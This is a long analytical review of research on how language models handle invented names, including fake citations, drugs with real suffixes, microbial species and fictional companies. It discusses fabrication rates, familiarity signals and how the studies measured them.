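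Khurana and colleagues interpret the increase as deference to authority, but for three of the models the pattern looks more like suspicion. When Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were given a fabricated reference, they made more errors on true claims but fewer on false ones, with reductions on false claims ranging from 6.5 points for Claude to 13.9 for Llama. These models therefore rejected more claims of both kinds, whereas a model that deferred to the reference would have accepted more of both.

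The suspicion doesn't seem to depend much on whether the reference is fake. Real references raised GPT-5.4 mini's errors on true claims by 15.6 points, and fabricated ones raised them by 19.6. This isn't surprising, because the references had no titles. A surname, a journal and a year could fit many real papers, so even an expert would struggle to say that no such paper existed.

This also affects what "hallucination" means in the study. If a model replies that it can't identify the reference and doubts the claim, it has abstained on the paper, but the scoring can count the answer as a hallucination if the claim happens to be true.

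The results differ by subject. With a fabricated reference, error rates on true general-knowledge claims ranged from 35% to 78% across the models. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 were at the top of that range, and GPT-5.4 mini reached 69%. Legal claims were the least affected in all seven models, often with no significant change.

Khurana and colleagues suggest that legal writing has a distinctive style, and that low error rates on legal claims left little room for an increase. The second suggestion is odd, because a low rate has more room to rise. The suggestion about style has some support, because the effect of a reference depended on its field. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7% of legal claims when the reference was also legal, and on 36% when it came from another field. References from other fields disrupted legal claims more in all seven models, and the difference was significant in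 five. But a medical journal is a strange source for a point of law, so a model that responds more cautiously to such a mismatch would produce the same result.

Neither explanation takes the test materials into account. The general-knowledge claims are short statements checked against Wikipedia, while the legal ones are holdings, the rules that courts state in deciding cases. The datasets didn't have proper references for general knowledge, so Khurana and colleagues borrowed details from the other three subjects to make the "real" ones. A difference between law and general knowledge in this test may come from the subject, the kind of claim or how well the claim fits the reference.

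The prestige of the journal made almost no difference. Average error rates varied by less than four points across four tiers of journal and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige. The position and form of the reference mattered more, with differences of 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening with "According to" was among the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models, and giving only a name and year was the least harmful in six. A test that used one format for invented papers and another for invented laws could therefore find a difference between them that was due to the format.

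None of this shows how often a model would summarise a paper that doesn't exist, and neither do audits of the references that models produce themselves.

### People and companies

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) includes both invented people and invented companies, but the study had a different purpose. Researchers sometimes train a model on made-up documents so that it treats a false claim as true, then examine how this affects its behaviour. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues wanted to know whether such training also damages the model's judgement about unrelated things. To find out, they needed a list of entities that the documents didn't mention.

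The researchers' list includes 47 made-up entities: nine people, such as Caldrin Opley; ten companies and institutes, such as Orrenhaus Labs and Fenvora Nutrition; ten AI systems; nine places; and nine objects. They searched the web for each made-up name and found no match. They also included 50 real entities and 49 from well-known fiction, such as Sherlock Holmes.

The last type is loosely labeled "objects". It includes a Crexylin Tablet and a Fostinel Serum, which sound like medicines, along with the Treaty of Vellmoor and the Borlumin Report. So the list also includes names from medicine, law and documents, but only a few of each.

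Nutter and colleagues asked existence questions, such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional?", and began the reply with "It is". They didn't wait for the model to write an answer. They read off the probability it gave to each of the two possible completions and calculated a score, in essence

$$\text{belief score} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

Each score is an average over seven wordings of the question and several system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Before any extra training, Qwen3-14B gave the made-up entities an average score of 5.5%, and Llama 3.3 70B gave them 16.6%. Both models scored real entities above 90%.

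These percentages are not fabrication rates, because the formula ignores everything the model might have written other than the two completions. For most of the seven wordings, the two completions together typically had a probability below 5%. If a model gives "real" a probability of 1% and "fictional" 4%, its belief score is 20%, though it would write something else 95% of the time.

Nutter and colleagues checked this by collecting written answers to the same questions about a sample of 40 made-up entities. Among answers that took a position, 1% to 4% of Qwen3-14B's, depending on the run, and 6% to 11% of Llama 3.3 70B's stated that the entity was real. These percentages exclude answers that only called the entity unfamiliar, which a fabrication rate would count as abstentions.

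The scores are also low partly because the researchers dropped any made-up entity that an unmodified model already rated as more likely real than not. Llama 3.3 70B rated four of the original 51 that way. With those four included, its average would have been between 19% and 23%. Dropping them is a sensible way to set a clean starting point for a study of later damage to a model's beliefs, but it removes the names that researchers studying fabrication would want to keep.

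They selected the wordings in a similar way, keeping the seven of fifteen candidates that clearly separated real entities from made-up ones. The plain question "Is X something that actually exists?" separated them by only 13 points in their early tests, while most of the wordings they kept did so by more than 75 points. The wording of an existence question can therefore make a model look well informed or nearly unable to tell real entities from made-up ones.

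The main results are averages over all the made-up entities, so they don't show whether people were more convincing than companies or places. A breakdown would use only nine or ten names per type. Judging by the spread of Llama 3.3 70B's scores, an average over ten names would be uncertain by about eight points either way, which is half the overall average.

The name itself may matter. The extra training used documents about an invented AI assistant called PRISM-4 and its maker, Nexus Research. Neither model should have had information about them before that training, yet Qwen3-14B gave these names an average score of 25% and Llama 3.3 70B gave them 38%, both far above their scores for the other made-up entities. "Nexus Research" sounds much more like a real company than "Haldricon Solutions", and some real firm may well use the name. One of the system prompts also seems to have referred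 to PRISM-4, which could have raised its score. The comparison is suggestive at best because it covers only five phrases for two entities.

Invented names are hard to choose for both people and companies. An ordinary name such as "Mary Thompson" or "Summit Consulting" almost certainly belongs to a real person or company, so a tester who uses it must add enough detail to rule out every real bearer. A tester can safely assume that nobody has a name as unusual as "Simven Trellock", but the model may reject it because it is strange.

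Training can easily change how readily a model accepts invented entities. After direct training on the documents, Qwen3-14B's average score for unrelated made-up entities rose from 5.5% to 58.9%, while its score for real ones hardly moved. The documents contained nothing about unrelated entities such as Orrenhaus Labs or Caldrin Opley. Nutter and colleagues limited the rise to 23.2% by training an earlier version of the model, from before its post-training, and then transferring the changes. This fits their view that direct training interferes with something the model learned in post-training. A breakdown by type would be needed to tell whether documents about a company and its AI system made other companies and AI systems more believable than people or places.

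### Why the rates can't be ranked

The medical tests give a usable rate for invented clinical details, but not for diseases alone. None of the studies above gives a usable rate for invented people, companies, papers, court cases or statutes. HalluLens comes closest for companies, with a single rate for businesses, events and products combined.

The single-subject studies differ in their models, questions and scoring as well as their subjects (see the table), so their percentages alone don't establish that models invent details more often about made-up medical entities than about made-up people.

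| Study | Year | Models | What is false | Question | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | 2025 | Six, including GPT-4o | A test, sign or disease | Patient description that contains the invented detail | Elaborating on the detail | 66% on average, 44% with a cautionary prompt |
| Dahl and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Llama 2 | Nothing in most questions, a premise about a real case in some | Specific questions about real court cases | A wrong answer about the case | 58% to 88% |
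| Khurana and colleagues | 2026 | Seven, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini | A reference attached to a true claim | Claim with an author, venue and year | A wrong answer about the claim | 16% to 47% |
| Nutter and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B, before extra training | People, companies, AI systems, places and objects | "Is X real or fictional?" and similar | No failure counted, only the relative probability of "real" | Average score of 5.5% and 16.6% |

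## Explanation one: how much the model has read about the category

Most models in HalluLens described invented bacteria far more often than invented medicines. One possible reason is that models have read more about medicines, because people write much more about medicines than about bacteria. But it isn't obvious whether reading more about a category should make a model more or less likely to describe an invented member of it.

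*Training-data density* is the amount of text in a model's training data about a category, or about names close to the invented one. These two amounts can be very different. For example, there is a huge amount of business news, but much of it is about large companies, and the training data may contain nothing about a typical small firm.

### Two arguments with opposite predictions

The first argument concludes that density lowers the fabrication rate:

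1. A model learns to recognise names that occur often in its training data.
2. In a dense category, it has seen most of the real members often enough to recognise them.
3. An unrecognised name in a dense category is therefore probably not real. In a sparse category, it could easily be a real thing that the model hasn't read about.
4. A model that abstains when a name is probably not real will abstain more often in dense categories.

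The third step is a matter of probability. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the names that users ask about are real, and the model recognises a share $c$ of those real names. If it never recognises an invented name, then

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{unrecognised}) = \frac{\pi(1-c)}{\pi(1-c) + (1-\pi)}$$

If 90% of the names are real and the model recognises 95% of the real ones, an unrecognised name has a 31% chance of being real. If the model recognises only 30% of the real ones, the chance is 86%, so it is reasonable to answer as if the thing exists.

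The second argument concludes that density raises the rate:

1. To describe something that doesn't exist, a model has to use what it has learned about similar things.
2. In a dense category, it has learned more names and more facts.
3. An invented name is then more likely to resemble a real one closely enough for the model to treat it as familiar.
4. Once the model treats the name as familiar, it has plenty of detail for an answer.

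The first argument assumes that models act on how likely a name is to be real, but a model could rate a name as probably false and still answer, especially if the question assumes the thing exists. It also requires training text that covers individual members of the category well, not just a lot of text about the category. The third step of the second argument is weak because a model that has read about thousands of drugs has also had more training in distinguishing similar names.

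Both arguments could be right, since they are about different stages of the same process. Let $f$ be the share of invented names that the model wrongly treats as familiar, and $g$ the share of the remaining names that it describes anyway. If it describes every name that seems familiar,

$$\text{fabrication rate} = f + (1-f)\,g$$

The first argument is that density lowers $g$, and the second is that density raises $f$. If $f$ were 5% and $g$ were 40% in a sparse category, the fabrication rate would be 43%. In a dense category where $g$ was 10%, the rate would be 37% if $f$ were 30%, but 55% if $f$ were 50%. So density could raise or lower the rate, depending on which effect is larger.

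### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

Both arguments assume that a model has an internal signal of familiarity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

The researchers took real basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested what the models knew about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out everything in between. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. To find general features, they judged each one by its worst result across the four types of entity.

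The best features worked for all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These features were clearest in the middle layers, after the model had processed the whole name.

To test whether these features affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Increasing the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's influence made refusals much rarer. Increasing the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to describe. The effects were weaker in the other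 two models. The changes were about twice the size of the model's normal internal signal at that point, but the researchers used equally large changes to random features as a control.

The "unknown" feature tracks whether the model can recall facts about an entity, not whether the entity exists. The unknown entities used to find it were all in Wikidata, so they were presumably real. A model with only this signal can't distinguish an invented film from an obscure one, and can only infer that an unfamiliar film is probably invented, as in the first argument. The same features also worked for players, films, cities and songs, so models may not need a separate mechanism for each category. Medicines, species and laws were not tested.

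Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced computations inside a Claude model, reports that the model declines to answer by default, unless a signal that the name is familiar switches that response off. The mechanism in Gemma 2 is somewhat different, since declining seems to depend mostly on a signal that the name is unknown. In both cases, the model is more likely to invent details about a made-up name if the name seems familiar.

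"Turquoise Submarine" shows what a misfire would look like in a dense category. Models have read an enormous amount about the Beatles. If the band's name and the word "Submarine" were enough to make the title seem familiar, the model would answer instead of declining. It might use facts about "Yellow Submarine" and say that Ringo Starr sang the invented song and that it came out in 1966. Details borrowed from a real neighbour are therefore a sign of a misfire, and Mo and colleagues found such details in many of the answers about invented drugs. In a sparse category, a misfire would probably produce a vaguer answer because the model has fewer neighbours to borrow from.

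Gemma 2 2B avoided this mistake, since its "unknown" feature was active on "Turquoise Submarine". That slightly favours the first argument, but it is a single example chosen as an illustration and doesn't show how often misfires happen.

### Rare names and invented names

If models respond to unfamiliarity rather than non-existence, they should treat rare real names much like invented ones. Jung and Gonen tested this with eight models, four types of question and two groups of names. For each combination, they calculated how often the model abstained on invented, rare real and common real names. Across the 64 combinations, the abstention rate for invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare names, but only 0.322 with the rate for common ones.

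When they abstained, most models also gave much the same mix of replies for invented and rare names. With common names, they more often declined to give a date or place while treating the thing as real.

A correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal. It would be perfect even if models abstained exactly 20 points more often on invented names than on rare ones in every combination. Part of the 0.755 must also come from general differences between models and questions, because a model that abstains readily will do so on both kinds of name. That tendency should also raise the correlation with common names, but many of the models rarely abstained on those, so there was less variation to correlate with.

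Even so, the result supports the first step of the first argument well. The names counted as rare could have up to 15 mentions in Dolma, the text collection Jung and Gonen searched. A handful of mentions seems to leave a name almost as unfamiliar to the model as one it has never seen.

The correlation is much weaker evidence about categories. The 64 combinations differ by model, question and broad group of names, not by category, and the comparison leaves out legal terms because none were rare enough. Models may still abstain more on an unfamiliar drug than on an unfamiliar festival because most real drugs are familiar to them. OLMo-7B, one of the eight models, would be well suited to testing this because its developers trained it on Dolma itself. Researchers could count how often the real members of each category appear in that data.

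Unfamiliar names can also affect what a model says about other things. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models to label true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions after a list of 100 statements about things that don't exist. Some lists used well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used newly invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

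The researchers counted how many true statements a model accepted at first but no longer accepted after the list. For cities, the median across models was 51% or 53% with made-up names, depending on how the researchers constructed the names, and 27% with fictional ones. For word meanings, it was 49% or 67% with made-up names and 34% with fictional ones. The difference was less clear for medicines.

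Dies and colleagues interpret these reversals as instability, but they could also reflect spreading doubt. After reading about 100 unfamiliar cities, a model may be less likely to treat the next one as real, even if it is, which would fit the first argument. But the models chose from three fixed answers and never had to describe an invented city, so the percentages don't measure how often models invent details. A model that chose "neither" for Surat, a real Indian city, might still write a confident paragraph about Norminsk.

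The study also had no direct measure of familiarity, because the researchers couldn't inspect the models' training data. They assumed it included text about famous fiction but not the names they had just made up. As a check, they measured how predictable the wording of each kind of statement was to the models, and statements about made-up names were the least predictable. This is reasonable evidence of a difference in familiarity, but fictional places also differ from made-up ones in other ways. A model may have learned that Bikini Bottom is fictional, for example, and be able to disregard it.

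### More training on one subject

A more direct test is to train a model on extra text about one subject and see how its fabrication rate changes. Jung and Gonen compared three specialised models with the general models they were based on, using about 1,000 invented terms from the relevant subject. The table gives fabrication rates averaged across four types of question.

| Subject | General model | Rate | Specialised model | Rate |
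|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90% | MedGemma 4B | 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 67% | BioMistral 7B | 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 64% | SaulLM 7B | 90% |

The rate fell by 43 points in one pair and rose by 9 and 26 in the others. With samples of this size, chance can't explain any of these changes. The two medical pairs are the most informative because their rates moved in opposite directions, which suggests that extra medical text doesn't always make models better, or always worse, at spotting invented medical terms.

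The text itself may have had little to do with MedGemma's lower rate. Developers who specialise a model can also change how readily it answers questions, and caution about medicine could have lowered the rate without improving recognition. Jung and Gonen tested each specialised model only on its own subject. If MedGemma's rate had also fallen by 40 points on invented festivals, that would suggest a general change in how readily it answers. A fall limited to medical terms could reflect either better recognition or caution about medicine.

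### Well-known and little-known places

HalluLens contains another possible test of the effect of density within a single kind of entity. Bang and colleagues gave each invented business and event a location, and sorted the locations into three groups by how often their names appear in digitised books. The fabrication rate should fall steadily from the least to the most mentioned places if the first argument is right, and rise if the second is.

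Bang and colleagues contradict themselves about the result. They state that the average fabrication rate was lowest for the middle group, but then explain why models should refuse less and hallucinate more about those places, which would make the rate highest there. They reason that a model can detect when it has little information about an obscure place, and has enough about a famous one to spot a false name, but is uncertain how much it has about places in between.

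As density increases, fabrication becomes more common and then less common if the middle group has the highest rate, or less common and then more common if it has the lowest. Either pattern is possible when density affects both $f$ and $g$, but a small difference between groups could also be chance. If each group contains a third of the 1,800 businesses and events, a typical model's rate for one group is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

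How often a place name appears in text is also only a rough measure of how much a model has read about businesses there. Books often mention Venice, but most of those mentions have nothing to do with its cafés. A famous city also has more real businesses than a small town, so an unfamiliar business name may be more plausible there, even if the model has read a lot about the city's businesses.

The ordinary Wikipedia questions in HalluLens are about real things, but they show more clearly how models respond to subjects they have read little about. Bang and colleagues sorted the source pages into ten groups by an importance score, which they used as a proxy for how often a page's content appears in training data. The Llama and Claude models refused more often when questions were about the most obscure pages. When they did answer, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet were wrong more often about obscure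 subjects, while Llama 3.1 405B's error rate stayed fairly level.

So models respond differently to obscurity, and Claude 3 Sonnet both refused more and made more mistakes. If the same is true of invented names, density could raise the fabrication rate for a category in one model and lower it in another. This might partly explain why the order of categories in PhantomBench changes so much between models.

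### False references and false medical codes

Two larger data sets appear to directly compare subjects the model has read a lot about with subjects it has read little about, but neither measures how the model responds to an invented name from a user. In both, the model produces the false name or number itself.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercially available models for academic references in four fields and checked 69,557 of the references against three databases. The share that failed the check was 26.6% in natural language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this order to training data, since AI researchers publish a great deal on the open web, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This explanation is an inference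 from publishing habits, because the study didn't measure how much text from each field was in the models' training data.

The check may also favour some fields. It counted a reference as real if its title, authors and year matched a database entry with a score of at least 80 out of 100. Of the references that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79. Another model searched the web for a sample of 75 references in that range and confirmed 71 as real. Counting every reference in the range as real lowers the overall share of false references from 42% to 17%. Naser also notes that one of the three databases is particularly useful for computer science and biomedical papers. Some of the gap between AI and structural engineering could therefore reflect what the databases contain, or how closely the models reproduced real titles.

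Other results do suggest that models invent more when their training data covers a subject thinly. When Naser asked for "recent and influential" references, 74% were false, compared with 55% for "seminal and foundational" ones, and all ten models did worse on the recent ones. Both figures are above the overall rate of 42%, so they must come from only part of the data. A model has had more chances to read about an old, famous paper, and may have finished training before a recent one appeared. Naser also describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

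These findings make it likely that models invent more references on subjects they have read less about, but don't show which of the two arguments is right. A model that has read about many real papers can fill a reading list with them instead of inventing some. When a user asks about a paper that doesn't exist, having read about real ones helps only if the model detects that this one isn't among them. It could also give the model more material for a false summary.

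The evidence from medical codes seems to point the other way. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) marked the clinical terms in hospital discharge summaries and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for each term's code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue that gives each clinical concept its own number. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models gave did not exist in the current American edition.

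The models gave non-existent codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, but the correlation between how common a concept was and how often they invented a code for it was only −0.039, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. They also invented codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, with an average correlation of 0.09. Born and colleagues suggest that this is because general codes occur more often in training data.

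The researchers estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, not from the models' training data, so their result doesn't show that density hardly matters. A concept can be very common in hospital notes even if its code rarely appears next to it in text that a model has read. Many of the phrases with the most invented codes were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, which supports this explanation. The models may have learned what MCV means without having learned its code.

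A standard correlation is also a limited test, because it measures how well a straight line fits and a few extremely common concepts can dominate it. If the rate of invention falls sharply between one mention and a hundred and then levels off, the correlation could be close to zero even though frequency matters a good deal for rare concepts.

### Is the subject the right unit?

The order of categories in HalluLens, with medicines at the bottom and bacteria at the top, doesn't clearly support the first argument. That argument depends on how much models have learned about individual products, which nobody has measured. Bang and colleagues made the medicine names from a long product list that must include many obscure brands. Models have read a huge amount about medicine, but they may not have read more about a typical product on that list than about a typical animal species.

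PhantomBench gives a stronger reason to doubt that the amount of text about a subject explains the differences. All six models fabricated more about invented diseases than about one-word medical names. Both groups are medical, so the total amount of medical text can't explain the gap.

The amount of text about similar names could still affect $f$. "Hemophilia lymphoma" combines two real medical words that models have read many times, whereas "Clutterine" has no such familiar parts. If familiar parts make the whole name seem familiar, $f$ would be higher for the diseases, as the second argument predicts. But the words in "hemophilia lymphoma" also suggest what kind of condition it is, so a model could work out a plausible description from them even if it didn't recognise the name.

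## Explanation two: predictable names and descriptions

A model could describe "hemophilia lymphoma" partly because of the words in its name, and partly because descriptions of diseases nearly always cover symptoms, causes and treatment. A *name template* is a pattern that recurs in a category's names, such as a drug suffix or "Battle of" plus a place. An *answer template* is the standard form of a description, such as giving a drug's class, use and side effects.

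An invented name that follows a template could seem familiar because part of it is familiar, which would raise $f$, the share of invented names that a model wrongly treats as known. Even if the name doesn't seem familiar, its form can indicate what kind of thing it would refer to. This should matter most in categories with strict naming conventions, such as drugs, diseases and species, and to some extent elections and battles. It should matter least for bookshops, companies and songs, because people can call those almost anything.

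An answer template helps once a model has started to describe something. Accounts of accidents, for example, usually give a place and a date. When Jung and Gonen asked where the "Delta Air train crash" had happened, Gemma 3 12B answered that it happened in North Tarrytown, New York, and was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on November 1, 2017. Neither model had any information about the event, but both produced the kind of detail that accounts of crashes usually include. Answer templates should therefore raise $g$, the share of unfamiliar names that a model describes anyway, mainly in categories with standard descriptions and mainly for questions about the details those descriptions include.

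Researchers can test the effect of the name separately from the effect of what the question asks for by changing one and keeping the other the same. Any difference in the fabrication rate then comes from the one they changed.

### Invented drugs with real suffixes

Drug names are useful for studying the effect of a name template because the World Health Organization standardises many of their endings to indicate a drug's class. Mo and colleagues started with an American Medical Association list of 655 affixes, recurring parts of drug names such as "-cillin", each with a definition of the class and an example of a real drug. They excluded two drugs with irregular names, leaving 653.

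For each affix, the researchers put together a group of three names, such as ampicillin, dimicillin and dimiglimto. The invented stems are as long as the real ones and appear in neither Wikipedia nor the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The researchers also checked by web search that no medication had any of the invented drug names. Dimicillin and dimiglimto have the same stem, so if models treat them differently, the suffix is the likely reason.

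Mo and colleagues gave the names to ten models in two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, a model answered "What is dimicillin?" by choosing among the definition that fits the suffix, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The open-ended task asked whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a condition that the real drug treats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each answer treated the drug as real, and agreed with human annotators in 92% of 300 cases.

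In both tasks, models accepted invented drugs with real suffixes more often than words with no drug suffix. In the multiple-choice task, larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemini models chose the definition that matched the suffix more often than the 7-billion-parameter models did. This may be because larger models have learned the suffixes better.

In the open-ended task, averaged over all 653 names, Qwen 2.5 7B treated 36% of the invented drugs with real suffixes as real, compared with 74% of the real drugs. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the figures were 39% and 55%. In the multiple-choice task, the two models chose the definition that fitted the suffix for about a quarter of the invented drugs and about half of the real ones. So even with a helpful suffix, these small general models didn't describe most of the invented drugs, and they also failed to accept many of the real ones.

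The open-ended question names a medical condition, so asking about dimicillin and bacterial infections already suggests an antibiotic. Mo and colleagues therefore also asked "What is dimicillin?", without answer options or a medical condition, and models still treated such names as real medications. They did so even when the researchers attached the suffixes to everyday words, as in "tablecillin". OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons before it answers, was the most cautious model in these extra tests.

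### Which suffixes work reliably

Models could accept a single invented name because of its stem, so Mo and colleagues also tested every affix with ten stems on OLMo 3 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B. They counted an affix as stable if models accepted the invented names consistently across stems. The strongest affixes often belonged to inhibitors, drugs that block a particular protein, such as the PARP and MEK inhibitors used against cancer. The drugs in each class do much the same thing, so the suffix predicts most of what there is to know about them.

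In the main text, Mo and colleagues conclude that few affixes work reliably, but in an appendix they describe stable effects as widespread, at least in OLMo. The difference may be partly due to what they counted. In the open-ended task, they counted an affix as stable if the model consistently gave "Yes" a probability of more than 50%, whether or not it also did so for words like dimiglimto, so a model that accepts almost any name would make every suffix look effective.

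Another of their analyses avoids this problem by comparing the invented drugs with fully invented words. They counted an advantage as reliable if it stayed above ten percentage points after subtracting one standard deviation. In the multiple-choice task, 23% of the invented drugs had a reliable advantage in OLMo and 33% in Qwen. In the open-ended task, none of the 653 did in either model. That supports the conclusion in the main text. Suffixes raise acceptance on average, but most of them don't do so dependably, and the effect is weaker when a model has to write an answer than when the right definition is among the options.

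### Affix, stem and holistic scores

Models may also rely on suffixes when they answer questions about real drugs. To measure this, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name:

- RR has the real stem and the real affix, as in ampicillin.
- NR has an invented stem and the real affix, as in dimicillin.
- RN has the real stem and an invented affix.
- NN has an invented stem and an invented affix, as in dimiglimto.

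Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to the definition that fits the affix, or to "Yes" in the open-ended task. The difference $p_{RR} - p_{NN}$ is the total signal, the extent to which the model distinguishes the real drug from a meaningless word. The three scores divide this total into parts:

$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p_{NR} - p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}}$$

$$\text{stem score} = \frac{p_{RN} - p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}}$$

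$$\text{holistic score} = \frac{p_{RR} - p_{NR} - p_{RN} + p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}}$$

The affix score is the share that the suffix produces alone, and the stem score is the share that the stem produces alone. The holistic score is the remaining share, which appears only when the real stem and the real suffix occur together.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for RR, 0.7 for NR, 0.2 for RN and 0.1 for NN. The total signal is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The affix score is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75, the stem score is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.125, and the holistic score is (0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.125. The three scores always add up to 1. In this example, three quarters of what looks like knowledge of the drug comes from its ending, and the model would be nearly as confident about an invented drug with the same ending.

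Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten sets of invented variants. They called a drug affix-dependent or holistic if the corresponding score was the largest by at least 0.1, and put it in a "no signal" group if the model didn't reliably distinguish it from a meaningless word. The table gives the number of drugs in these three main groups. The other drugs depended mainly on the stem or had mixed scores.

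| Model and task | Affix-dependent | Holistic | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 384 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, open-ended | 80 | 172 | 334 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, open-ended | 110 | 187 | 258 |

There are more affix-dependent drugs than holistic ones in the multiple-choice task, but fewer in the open-ended one. A suffix is often enough to identify a drug's class from four options, but it is less useful for judging whether the drug treats a particular condition.

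A score can also be above 1 or below 0. Antazoline, a real antihistamine, had an affix score of 2.27 and a holistic score of −1.52 in OLMo. An affix score above 1 means that the model accepted invented names with that ending more readily than the real drug. When the researchers asked OLMo whether antazoline was effective for allergic conjunctivitis, it described a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. It also added an unrequested section on safety. The shared ending seems to have led the model to the wrong drug, and the usual form of a drug description gave it a list of topics to cover.

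In the same way, models describe invented drugs using facts about real ones. Such facts made up the whole of 31% of the checked answers, and another 47% mixed them with details that Mo and colleagues couldn't trace to any drug, so 78.6% in total contained facts about real drugs. The researchers often found that the model had treated the invented name as another name for an existing product. The remaining 21.4% contained nothing traceable, so a model can also write about an invented drug without using facts about a particular similar drug.

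Mo and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models. They ran OLMo on a fully invented word and replaced part of its internal state with the state from a run on a name with a real suffix. Replacing the state at the end of the name raised the probability of the matching answer, mostly at roughly layers 2 to 10 of 32. Using the state from a name with only a real stem had a much weaker effect. For affix-dependent drugs, restoring the suffix reproduced most of the effect of restoring the whole name.

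The researchers then found a single direction in the model's internal state that controlled its response to these names. Pushing the state one way along this direction at layer 8 made OLMo reject 84% of the invented drugs it had been most likely to define. Pushing it the other way made the model define 76% of those it had most clearly rejected. This is good evidence that the suffix causes the model to accept the name, at least in the multiple-choice task. The direction may be related to the signals for known and unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues found.

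### From Amber Field to correct Latin

Species names follow a stricter pattern than drug names. Each has a capitalised genus and a lower-case second word, usually in Latin form. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, an undated page about their Helmholtz project, Münch, Safaei and colleagues suggest that this regularity lets a model mistake an invented species for a real one, since even a new name looks right at a glance.

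To test this, they made 200 names in four sets of 50, from playful English to correct Latin. One set pairs English words, as in "Amber Field" or "Crimson Horizon". Another combines Latin words, as in "Solispira lumina". A third puts an invented second word after a real genus, as in "Mycobacterium ferrum", and a fourth puts a real second word after an invented genus, as in "Temporibacter coli".

In the full study, *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* by Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), the 57 models rated their own knowledge of each microbe as limited, moderate or extensive, or answered "NA" if they didn't recognise the name. Of 11,399 answers, 33.6% claimed some knowledge of a species that doesn't exist. GPT-5 nano had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B had the highest, at 92%. GPT-5's rate was 2.5%. These rates measure claims of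 knowledge, so they aren't directly comparable with the fabrication rates for bacteria in HalluLens, where models had to write about the species and the question didn't offer a way to decline.

Münch and colleagues chart the answers for each type of name, but their discussion concentrates on differences between models. The totals still limit how much the name template can explain. Llama 3.2 3B rejected only 16 of the 200 names, so it must have claimed knowledge of at least 34 of the 50 English pairs, even if all 16 rejections were in that set. "Amber Field" has no Latin form for the model to recognise, so the question alone was enough for the model to treat it as a bacterium. GPT-5 nano was wrong about only one name, so correct Latin had almost no effect on it. The form of the name can make a large difference only for models between these two extremes.

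The wording of the question mattered too, at least for weaker models. Offering "NA" as an answer barely changed how often Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of the names, which was 98% of the time without the option and 97.5% with it. The rate fell to 74% when the question also defined each level of knowledge in detail, for example by describing a species with limited information as one with fewer than ten scientific articles. The detailed criteria may have helped because they were based on specific evidence, such as published papers and genome sequences, instead of a general impression of the name.

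The design could also help separate the effect of a name's form from that of its familiar parts. "Solispira lumina" and "Mycobacterium ferrum" both look like species names, but only the second contains a real genus. Training data includes a lot of text about *Mycobacterium* because the genus includes the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. If names like the second mislead models much more often, the text about the genus probably matters more than the Latin form. A real genus can also mislead models about real species. When Münch and colleagues checked a sample of models' new claims about real species, the contradictions were mostly about cell shape, which a model can easily generalise from the rest of the genus.

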